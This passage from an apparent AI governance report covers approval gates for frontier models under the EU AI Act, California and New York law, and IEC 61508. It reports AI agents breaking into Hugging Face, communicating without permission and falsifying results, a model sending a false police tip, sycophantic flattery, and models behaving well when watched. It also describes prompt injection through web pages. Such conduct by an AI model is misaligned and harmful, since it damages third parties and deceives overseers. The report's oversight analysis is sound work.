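| Containment during research | Only if somebody must approve the environment first | OpenAI has security requirements | Depends on the workload | Yes, for workloads that do not meet the requirements |
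| Alignment tests before internal deployment | Yes | OpenAI has published little about them | OpenAI has published little about this | Yes, if a failed test blocks access |

The safety case for training comes closest to a second gate. Its main weakness is that reviewers must decide whether an argument is convincing with no standard for how much risk is acceptable, so they can approve almost anything. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) goes further, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that companies under commercial pressure would continue with "a stamp of approval". Westover is discussing cases for deployment, but the objection applies equally to training, where reviewers have less evidence because the model is unfinished.

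Outside assessors could make approval harder to obtain on a weak argument. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to study alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

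- training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- the model has not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are structured like a safety case and cover the period that a release gate leaves out. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that they give less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. None of the assessors can veto a training run.

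### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal models

A company can change or abandon its own rules, so it matters whether the law also applies before release. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on the model being placed on the market, and Internal Model 1 was not a product. In its first statement in July, OpenAI referred to "an even more capable pre-release model", but by August it was describing an internal-only model that it had never intended for the public. If these are the same model, the wording could matter legally, because pre-release testing is part of the lifecycle of a model that the Act will cover, but the Act may never apply to a model that stays off the market.

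Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, leaves room for at least four arguments that it covers internal use:

1. *The company's own use counts as putting a system into service.* The Act applies when a provider first uses its own AI system in the EU for its intended purpose. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that introduce the Act, adds that a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market. Against this, most frontier research takes place in the United States.
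2. *Some internal work is essential to a product.* Recital 97 excludes a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes a chatbot's code or generates its training data is arguably essential. But a recital can only help to interpret the articles and cannot create a duty that they lack.
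3. *Staff in the EU are using the system.* The Act covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, if they are located in the EU. A developer with an office in Dublin or Paris could be one. However, a deployer's duties are much lighter than those of a company that provides a model with systemic risk.
4. *The output reaches the EU.* The Act also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if people in the EU use their system's output. Code that an internal model writes for a product might qualify. This rule refers to systems, though, and a court might consider the link between a research experiment and a later product too remote.

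In a memorandum on internal deployment, Apollo Research makes a similar argument based on Article 2 and treats the Act's two research exemptions as the main source of objections. One of them, Article 2(6), excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Internal Model 1 seems to fit, since a few researchers used it for research. The reply is that a company whose research feeds into commercial models does not have science as its sole purpose. If it did, nearly everything inside an AI laboratory would be exempt.

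Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Although the agents acted on real systems, the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant this test to stay in isolation. On that reading, a company keeps the exemption if its test escapes by accident but loses it if it carefully plans a test in the real world. The Commission has reason to resist this reading because the result is odd for a safety law.

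Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings. If it does, it could leave these questions unsettled by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. It could avoid the hardest argument about scope by focusing on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on the market that also took part in the break-in. It could also cite Measure 4.2 of the Code, which, read literally, covers internal use. It is less certain that the incident reporting rules apply, since The Next Web notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in.

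### California and New York

American state law is clearer about internal use but requires less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

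These companies send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. California thus requires the company to consider internal use as a separate decision, which the EU Act does not clearly do. But the company writes the criteria and does not need the state's consent. The law also does not define "extensively". Few employees used Internal Model 1, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several models in its July experiments, so it could argue either way about whether such use was extensive.

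OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU rules, follows the narrower part of this duty. Its process for severe risks applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". The internal cases are those where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight, so the process might not cover an internal model that posed a different danger, such as helping an employee build a weapon.

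SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The break-in does not obviously qualify, since nobody was hurt and the law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. One category of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which might count, but the law excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking benchmark is also a test of deception.

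New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes most of its approach from California. It likewise relies on published frameworks and disclosure to the state, and does not require companies to get approval before training a model or using it internally. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California allows. In both states, the practical effect depends on how closely officials examine what they receive. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices on such questions to influence AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

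### Three gaps in the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the 2025 American and European rules treat models that companies use only internally. It identifies three gaps, and the Hugging Face incident six months later fits all three.

First, when a rule's scope is unclear, a company can argue that the rule does not apply to an internal system, as with Internal Model 1 under the EU Act. Second, companies assess compliance at particular moments, while internal systems keep changing. The model behind the break-in became more likely to communicate without permission during a training run, and a single assessment could easily have missed this.

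The third gap is that regulators know much less than companies about internal models and may not know that a particular one exists. Even inside OpenAI, one team saw the warning signs, but the people in charge of the July response did not understand them. The public learned of the intrusion because the victim detected it. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's network, people outside the company might never have heard of them.

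These gaps reinforce one another, since a regulator that has never heard of a model cannot argue that the law covers it. Quarterly summaries like California's reduce the third gap a little. They do less about the second, because a summary of an assessment also describes only one point in time, and an incident can unfold well within three months. The July attack took less than two weeks from the new message board to the alert.

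By the test for claim (c), internal use in July clearly lacked assurance comparable to that at release. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, and no independent assessor had judged whether the test should go ahead. OpenAI's later measures provide better evidence and some outside scrutiny, but no public criteria for when a training run or an internal test is too dangerous to start. Other developers may do better or worse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, but a policy that calls for tests during training does not by itself establish who must stop a run.

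### Freedom to do research before release

The main argument against more gates before release is that researchers have to work with dangerous models to make them safe. If testers had to prove a model safe before testing it, they could never begin, because the proof comes from the test. Training also involves many small experiments, most of which fail, and formally reviewing each one would take up the time of the experts needed for safety work.

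A strict gate could also discourage testing. Westover warns that if a company must stop whenever a model appears dangerous, it has less reason to run the model on tasks where it might behave badly, such as cyber evaluations. The public would then know less about what the strongest models can do. Some of OpenAI's most useful evidence about misaligned agents came from an evaluation that went wrong, and a company that expected a long shutdown after every such discovery might search less thoroughly for problems.

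An internal model also has only a few users, whom the company knows and can supervise, whereas a released model may reach millions of people, some of whom will try to misuse it. A lower standard of proof therefore seems reasonable for internal use.

This last argument holds for misuse but is much weaker for a model's own actions. Hugging Face was not a user of Internal Model 1 and had not agreed to take part in a test, yet it bore much of the harm. The number of authorised users is a poor measure of exposure when one experiment can launch thousands of agents able to reach other people's computers.

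The circularity disappears if the gate covers the conditions of a test and the test itself measures the model's abilities. Before the agents start, a reviewer can ask whether the environment is secure enough, whether somebody is watching the agents, and who will stop them. Researchers can answer these questions without knowing how well the model hacks. They could still remove the model's refusals, as OpenAI did, while keeping the monitors on.

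Not every experiment would need a review. OpenAI already applies its strictest monitoring only above a certain level of capability, and only when models use tools. A company could use the same criteria for its gate, so that a small, isolated model could run without review but a large group of agents trained to be persistent could not. To limit the incentive to skip testing, the gate could also apply to any use of a strong model with tools, tested or not.

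Such a gate would take time and computing power, and reviewers would sometimes delay harmless work. But OpenAI has now lost more by not having one. It stopped its newest training runs for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and moved researchers to security work while racing its competitors.

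## Changes to a model and its use after release

A release decision applies to one version of a model, with the tools, safeguards and users that the developer expected at the time. Any of these can change within weeks. The model usually keeps its name, so there may be no new launch to prompt a review of the original approval.

### How an approved model becomes riskier

Some changes come from the developer. Further post-training can alter a model's abilities and tendencies, and a new tool lets a model do things it could previously only describe. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had already been released when it sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Without live internet access, it could have written the tip but not submitted it.

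More computing power per answer can have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a browser took 29 hours. A product that stopped every task after a day would have prevented it, and a longer time limit would make it possible again without changing the model's parameters.

Other changes come from companies that build on a model, such as a bank that connects it to a payment system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, points out that a system designed for a low-risk purpose can move into the Act's high-risk class when somebody uses it in a new field. Products built on general-purpose models are especially hard to classify because their intended purpose is less clear.

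Wider use also leads to more harm, even if each conversation is as safe as before. Suppose a model causes serious harm once in 10 million conversations. With a million conversations a day, this happens about once every ten days, and with 500 million it happens 50 times a day.

Finally, safeguards can weaken while the model stays the same. Attackers may share a prompt that gets past a filter, or a software fault may disable a monitor. Outsiders may also find prompts and scaffolding that draw out abilities the developer's testers missed. The UK AI Security Institute's experts eventually got around the safeguards of every system they tested, so a developer should expect such discoveries.

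### An update that passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how further training changed a model already in wide use. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

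The update did go through a go/no-go decision. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

By Sunday, April 27, users' reactions and internal data had shown the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

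OpenAI also realised that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. This made flattery more dangerous, and no test of the model alone could have detected the change in use. OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to let behaviour problems block future launches.

The EU Code appeared that July, and it is unclear whether it would require a full assessment of a similar update today. Flattery is not one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. Public mental health is among the examples they must consider when they look for other systemic risks, but a company could conclude that the update's effect on it was too small to count.

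### Monitoring and incident reports

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor a model for as long as they offer it on the market, to find out whether its risks might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The measure lists eleven methods, including anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of known malware, and privacy-protecting analysis of usage records. Signatories must take these methods into account but need not use them all. If they run their own products on the model, they must also monitor it in those products.

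Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. Signatories must search for them in sources such as police reports, news stories and social media, and tell users and other companies how to report them. The deadline for the first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
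| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model was involved. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

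The deadlines are counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so they depend on how good its monitoring is. If Commitment 9 applied to the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on July 21, its report was due on July 26, 15 days after the attack began.

### Deliberate changes and changes in the surroundings

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples cover nearly all the changes described above:

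- one of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come about;
- the model has changed through further training, new tools or more computing power;
- people use the model differently or have built it into new systems;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new test methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong.

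The fourth example means that one company's accident can require others to reassess their own models. The fifth means that an assessment can become out of date even if neither the model nor its use has changed.

When the company must update the report depends on what triggered the update. If the trigger is a deliberate change to the model, the company must complete a full assessment and update the report before it makes the changed version available. This meets the four-part definition of a gate because the company can decide against the change, its framework contains the criteria, someone in the company has to approve the result, and the changed version cannot be made available until then. Claim (a), that release is the only binding point, is therefore false under the Code.

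If the cause is external, such as a newly published way around a safeguard, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after it finds out to complete the update, and the model can stay in use meanwhile. The Code sets no deadline in days, because a company may need an afternoon to confirm one jailbreak but months to study a change in how people use the model. If the company concludes that the risk has become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

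The gate for deliberate changes has a weakness, because the company decides whether a change undermines its justification enough to need an update. A developer that makes ten small changes in a year might judge each one harmless even if their combined effect is large. The April 2025 update shows how this could happen, since OpenAI tested its improvements separately before combining them.

Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. The new report must rest on another full assessment. A company can skip it in three cases:

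1. The model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report.
2. The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every systemic risk.

None of these exceptions removes the duty to update a report when its justification fails. An unchanged model still needs a new assessment if attackers learn how to defeat its safeguards. But the company has to notice this itself, with no fixed date for checking.

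### Operation and modification in IEC 61508

Three of the sixteen phases in IEC 61508 cover the years after start-up. In phase 14, the operators record every test, fault and change, and every demand (an occasion when the safety system had to act). IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, contains a model procedure in which they compare the actual rates of failures and demands with those predicted in the design. If either actual rate is too high, they revise the risk analysis, and they request a modification if the protection is no longer sufficient.

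If the tank's owner assumed one mistaken valve closure a year but the records show five, the expected interval between bursts falls from about 1,140 years to about 230, far short of the 1,000 the owner requires. An AI developer could likewise state how many attacks a day it assumes in its safety argument, and reassess the argument if its logs show more.

According to Lundteigen, the operators also need a substitute whenever a safety function is out of service, and they must monitor it. For an AI model, this could mean switching off its most dangerous tools while a system that monitors accounts is under repair.

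A modification, phase 15, follows a fixed order:

1. An authorised person issues a request that names the hazards the change might affect, the change itself and the reason for it. The reason may be poor performance, a new law or a different use of the equipment.
2. The team analyses the impact. It also considers other changes under way at the same time, and the safety of the plant while the work is in progress.
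3. The result determines whether the change may go ahead.
4. If the change affects functional safety, the team returns to the earliest phase that it touches and carries out every later phase again, including validation.

The second step would have helped with GPT-4o, where the danger came from the combination of changes. IEC also warns engineers not to assume that the tests used at installation still suit a plant in operation.

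The general parts of the standard require an impact analysis without explaining how to do one. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues propose a method in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* Engineers start with traceability records, which link each requirement to the code, tests and earlier analyses that depend on it, and use them to find everything a change might affect. They then assess the risks, including the risk of leaving the system unchanged, choose suitable tests, and afterwards review what went well. Myklebust and colleagues warn that the analysis becomes extremely difficult and costly without traceability.

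Impact analysis, which traces what a change could affect, is hard to apply when an AI model is trained further. An engineer who edits one module of a controller's program can look up which functions use it. Further training adjusts a huge number of parameters at once, and nobody can look up which of the model's behaviours those parameters affect. Impact analysis therefore works better for changes to the parts around a model, such as its tools, filters and monitors. After further training, it is safer to assume that any earlier test result may no longer hold.

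Before decommissioning (phase 16), the team must also analyse the impact on neighbouring equipment. If a developer uses an old model to monitor newer ones, for example, retiring it would remove one of the newer models' safeguards. The Code has no separate step for such side effects.

### Adding web access to a released model

In the hypothetical example from the discussion of the Code's safety margins, the company released its model with an account monitor and restricted tools, which kept a red team's success rate within the working limit of 5%. Some months later, the company wants to let the model search the web and fill in online forms for every user.

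Web access creates at least two new dangers. The model can look up software flaws that became public after its training data ended. A web page can also contain hidden instructions, which the model might follow as if the user had typed them. The account monitor reads only what users type, so it would miss the hidden instructions.

Under the Code, the change might proceed as follows:

1. The company decides that web access undermines its justification, because the monitor no longer sees every instruction the model receives.
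2. It starts a full assessment, with outside evaluators. It reuses the parts of the old one that still apply, such as its analysis of how a thief might copy the parameters.
3. A red team hides instructions on web pages and achieves break-ins on nine of 100 networks. This is above the limit, so web access has to wait. Users keep the old version.
4. The company extends the monitor to web pages and stops the model from submitting forms. In a second assessment, the red team succeeds on three networks.
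5. The company approves the updated Model Report, with a log of what has changed, and switches on web access. The AI Office must receive the report within five business days of its approval, which may be after people have started using the new feature.

Under IEC 61508, an authorised manager would first issue a request describing the change and the hazards. The impact analysis would show that the monitor's specification assumed all instructions come from users. That assumption dates from the hazard analysis in phase 3, so the team would return to that phase and add a hazard, a stranger controlling the model through a web page. It would then write a requirement, for example that nothing on a web page may start an action the user has not requested. The team would assign this requirement to a safeguard, revise the plans, build and install the safeguard, and validate the whole arrangement.

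Both processes lead to a similar monitor. The company following the Code found the flaw because its red team thought of hiding instructions on web pages, while the IEC team found it by checking an old assumption against the proposed change, before building anything. A careful signatory to the Code could also find it that way, since a full assessment begins with identifying risks and writing scenarios. But IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis for every modification of a safety system, while the Code requires a full assessment only if the company thinks the change matters enough. An independent assessor under IEC 61508 would also examine the impact analysis, whereas the Code's outside evaluators only have to test the model.

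The outcome changes if a different company adds the web access. Suppose a travel agency pays to use the model over the internet and connects it to a browser. The agency does not train the model, so it falls well short of the Commission's threshold for becoming a provider of the model. For the original developer, the browser counts as a change in the model's surroundings. The developer may learn of it only through monitoring, and then has a reasonable time to update its report. Users face much the same danger whichever company adds the web access, but when the agency does, they may face it before anyone has assessed it.

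### Six months at the current pace

A six-month interval is long in this field. At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the task length leading models can handle grows over six months by a factor of:

2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

If the trend continues, the best public models would go from 27 hours on the harder tasks in November 2026 to about 86 hours by May 2027. If the doubling time were off by 10%, a larger error than ErnestScribbler found in any version of the reanalysis, the growth factor over those six months would be between about 2.9 and 3.6. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that has not been tested.

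This growth occurs from one model to the next, so it does not mean that a single model's abilities triple after release. A newer model can still make an older one more dangerous, for example by helping attackers search for prompts that defeat the older model's safeguards. Faster progress also produces better tests and tools, which may show that the first assessment underestimated the older model.

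Rapid progress also weakens the six-month rule. If a company releases successors as quickly as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, a model may no longer be among the company's most capable when its first regular update is due, even though many customers still use it. The newest model then gets a fresh assessment, but the older one is reassessed only if somebody notices a problem. Anthropic partly fills this gap with periodic Risk Reports that cover all its released models.

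### Withdrawal and published parameters

OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Every user of a hosted model depends on the developer's servers, so the developer can replace the model, add a filter, block an account or shut the service down.

Withdrawing a model cannot take back instructions that a user has already received or repair a network that an agent has already damaged. Withdrawal also comes too late if nobody notices the harm. Flattery was easy to spot because millions of people saw it, but a user who gets help with a weapon has strong reasons to keep quiet.

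If a developer publishes the parameters, it loses most of these controls. It can delete its download page and change the licence, but existing copies continue to work. People can run them without filters or monitors and train them to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot see how people use these copies, so monitoring has to rely on public sources and voluntary reports.

Under the Code, a company's duty to protect a model's parameters ends when it publishes them. Its duty to monitor the model under Measure 3.5 ends when it stops offering the model, even if thousands of copies remain in use. Measure 4.2 mentions recall but provides no way to recover a downloaded file.

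Suppose a model has an undiscovered flaw that leads to ten serious misuses a day. If the developer hosts the model, finds the flaw after 20 days and fixes it a day later, the flaw causes 210 misuses. If the developer publishes the model and people go on using downloaded copies for three years, the flaw causes about 10,950, or 52 times as many. To keep the expected harm the same, a developer that would accept a 5% chance of such a flaw when deciding whether to release a hosted model should accept only about 0.1% when deciding whether to publish one.

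The real ratio could be much higher or lower. People may abandon an old model when better ones appear, and publishing a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already free to download. Publishing the parameters also lets outside researchers find flaws the developer missed, although the developer cannot force anyone to install the fix. Publication still cannot be reversed, so the evidence for it has to cover tools, uses and attacks that do not exist yet.

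Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards that suit how a company distributes its model and that withstand attempts to train them away. One of its examples is to hold back the parameters at first. The company could host the model for six months and watch how people attack it, so that it has evidence from real use before deciding whether to publish the parameters, a step it cannot undo.

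## The arguments for one gate and for several

A developer that hosts a model for six months before deciding whether to publish its parameters has added a second gate. Gates at earlier points, such as before training or internal use, are more controversial. The argument for concentrating on release runs as follows:

1. Large-scale harm to people outside the company usually requires someone outside to have access to the model.
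2. Release is a distinct event that outsiders can see and the law can define.
3. Refusing costs less before release than after it.
4. A release has one named decision-maker, whom others can hold to account.
5. Developers, assessors and regulators have limited time, so they should spend most of it on the release decision.

### Whether outside harm needs outside access

Access matters most for deliberate misuse. Suppose one person in a million would use a model for a serious attack. A developer with 5,000 employees has about a 0.5% chance of employing such a person, while a product with 500 million users would have about 500 of them.

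A model that acts on its own can cause harm without an attacker, however, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears much worse than the summer's incidents. He warned in September that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like the one that breached Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

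Defenders of a single gate can answer that no known incident came near that scale, and that a company can contain its agents better without adding a gate. But the modest harm so far is only mildly reassuring, because models are improving quickly. *Artificial intelligence update*, by the UK's minister for AI (Narayan, 2026), cites government tests in which the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The premise therefore holds mainly for misuse.

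### Whether release is easier to see and define

Customers and journalists notice a release, so a company can't easily skip the gate without anyone finding out. People outside the company may not know that a training run has begun, so a rule about training runs depends more on the company's honesty.

But release is not always a distinct event. Selected partners used Anthropic's Mythos 5 for months while European officials were still negotiating for access, and a new tool can change what a released model can do without another launch. Lawmakers can make other events visible by requiring companies to report them. The EU already requires companies to report some models during development. A law could also require a report when a company starts a training run above a certain size or first gives a large group of agents internet access.

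Companies have an incentive to work around any such threshold, for example by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. Vague thresholds also leave room for dispute, as with California's unexplained word "extensively". These problems are good reasons to choose simple triggers and help explain why regulation began with release, but they don't justify leaving everything before release to the company.

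### Whether refusing is cheaper before release

Before release, no customer depends on the model and nobody has downloaded it. Withdrawing it after release interrupts other people's work and comes too late if its parameters have been published.

One objection is that a company can switch off a hosted model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A dependable switch would reduce the harm from a mistaken release, but it would have the same limits as any other withdrawal.

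An opposing argument is that refusing costs least before training. If a model costs $1 billion to train, an executive who refuses to release it writes off the whole sum, but refusing to start the run would avoid that loss.

Defenders of a late decision reply that nobody knows before training which models will turn out dangerous. If one in ten proves too dangerous to release, a company that waits for the evidence loses $100 million per model on average, while a company that refuses every run that might be dangerous could lose all ten models. This argument supports deciding late about abilities that only tests can reveal, but not about matters that people can check before the run, such as whether the company can contain the model.

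### Whether one person can be held to account

A single gate makes it clear who is responsible if a release goes badly. At OpenAI, the CEO or someone the CEO names makes the release decision. With several gates, officials at the earlier ones can say that a later reviewer should have caught the problem.

However, someone who signs a decision without understanding it is accountable for it only formally. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that signing without understanding is becoming more likely. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Now they may write it in a hurry, or have an AI model write a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

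One proposal is that the decision-maker should understand four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the company has framed the decision in that way. The company would record its grounds in an "Understanding Basis", which has to show that the argument holds together, rests on evidence, and agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it does not. It also has to show that any simplifications are accurate enough for the decision. For example, the assumption that 10,000 reworded prompts amount to 10,000 independent tests might fail this requirement.

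The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", a short argument that their own understanding is sufficient. They have to be able to explain the material, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. A chief executive might have to predict what would happen if attackers learned to evade the account monitor.

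Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that makes robots for shared workplaces and is deciding whether to let a frontier AI agent write the robots' code. They examined the risk of scheming, in which an agent secretly works against the people it serves. They also wrote tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether they would expose an ill-informed executive.

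The proposal is still a useful reply to the objection, because it would let an auditor examine what the accountable person knew. But it is not an argument for a single gate, since every gate could have its own named decision-maker with such a statement.

### Asking an earlier question

In the robot trial, trying to understand the case changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. Barrett and colleagues observe that when one of these is hard to understand, changing another may solve the problem.

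Suppose that six months before a planned launch, an AI developer's chief executive cannot explain how the company's tests would expose a model that hides its abilities. The company does not yet have good grounds for deciding whether to release the model. It could instead decide whether to keep investing in the evidence that a release would need, by asking what evidence would be convincing, whether anyone could obtain it in time, and what it would cost.

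If the researchers have a promising test, the company pays for it and sets a date to review the results. If nobody can describe evidence that would settle the matter, the company can redesign the model or abandon it before spending another six months. Staff would also learn early which evidence they need to collect during training, because some of it might be impossible to recover later.

Asking the question early carries a risk, because a company that has paid for a year of safety evidence may be even more reluctant to refuse deployment at the end. The earlier decision is also a gate only if something, such as training or internal use, has to wait for the answer; otherwise it only settles how money is spent.

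### The case for several gates

Much of the case for several gates rests on the dangers that arise in training or internal use. A gate fits naturally before a training run, when somebody has to confirm that the monitoring works, and after an alert, when somebody has to decide whether the run may resume. Both decisions are necessary even if, as opponents may object, continuous monitoring suits a model that changes during training better than a check at the start.

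Another argument for an early gate is that refusing a project early leaves more ways to fix the problem, since the developer can still change the training data. But the evidence is weakest at the start, so an early gate might stop harmless projects or let everything through unless it were limited to questions staff can already answer, such as whether containment is strong enough.

Supporters also want someone outside the company, whose income does not depend on the launch, to control at least one gate. Critics object that officials know less about the models, may bow to political pressure, and could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. Supporters reply that an outside gate need not replace the developer's own. The company would first have to convince itself, and the official would then look for what it had missed, though this works only if the official can see something the company did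 not.

### Why two gates can be little better than one

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many unsafe models a release gate catches. Suppose a gate stops 80% of unsafe models. Of every 100 unsafe models, 20 get through. A second gate that is equally good, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with the first gate's, stops 16 of those 20. Only four reach the public:

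0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

The calculation assumes that the second gate is as good at catching the first gate's misses as it is at catching unsafe models in general. This is doubtful because the unsafe models that pass the first gate are the ones whose dangers are hard to see. If the same executives look at the same test results twice, a model whose dangers the tests missed will pass both times. The benefit of a second gate depends on how many of the first gate's misses it catches.

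| Share of the first gate's misses that the second also misses | Unsafe models that pass both gates |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent gates) | 4% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 100% (identical gates) | 20% |

A company with two closely related gates would thus miss nearly 20% of unsafe models, about as many as with one gate, while appearing to have checked twice.

Gates are more independent when they use different evidence as well as different reviewers. IEC 61508 grades the independence of the people who assess a system, but two unconnected organisations can make the same mistake if they rely on the same test scores. One gate might rely mainly on tests of the model's abilities, and the other on records of what the model did during internal use. The same problem could still make both kinds of evidence misleading, for example if the model behaves well whenever it suspects that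 someone is watching.

Independent gates also make more false alarms. If each wrongly stops 10% of safe models, the two together stop 19% of them.

The calculation applies to harm that would follow release, because either gate could prevent it. Only the earlier gate could prevent a model from attacking another company's servers during training, so that gate is worth having even if it shares all its evidence with the later one.

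### Delay, routine approval and blurred responsibility

Four reviews of ten working days each would add eight weeks if all other work stopped during them. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task that leading models can handle grows by about 40% in eight weeks. A company that waited while its competitors did not would fall noticeably behind. Delay can also reduce safety, for example when a model could help defenders find security flaws before criminals do. Reviewers can shorten the delay by working alongside the developers, but they then become more familiar with the team and perhaps less willing to stop its work.

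Approval can also become routine. Suppose one model in 50 is too dangerous to proceed, and a panel reviews ten a year. The panel would encounter such a model about once in five years and approve everything else. Its members could easily start to see approval as the purpose of the meeting. To keep them alert, a company could occasionally give them a case with a planted flaw, as some airports do with baggage screeners.

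Responsibility becomes blurred when each reviewer counts on the others. In the illustrative example, two independent gates lose their whole advantage over a single gate that stops 80% if each becomes careless enough to stop only about 55%:

0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20

Giving each gate a different question and its own named decision-maker would help keep each decision-maker from assuming that another had checked. For example, one person might be responsible for judging whether the test environment is secure, and another for judging whether the public safeguards are good enough.

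### The UK committee's ten gaps

On November 18, 2026, a committee of the British House of Commons published a broad critique of the country's arrangements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps. Several of them correspond to missing gates:

- no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable;
- no statutory power to obtain access to models;
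- too little control over training, containment and internal use;
- no requirement for proof of safety before release;
- no power to restrict or halt deployment;
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.

The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator and currently relies on companies' cooperation. Nothing guarantees action if its assessment of a model differs from the company's.

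If the government filled all these gaps, officials could say no both before and after release. But the committee cannot make law, and most of the developers concerned are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could stop a company from offering a model to British customers, but it could do little about a training run in California. Stricter powers might also make companies less willing to share models voluntarily, though the committee points out that they can stop sharing at any time.

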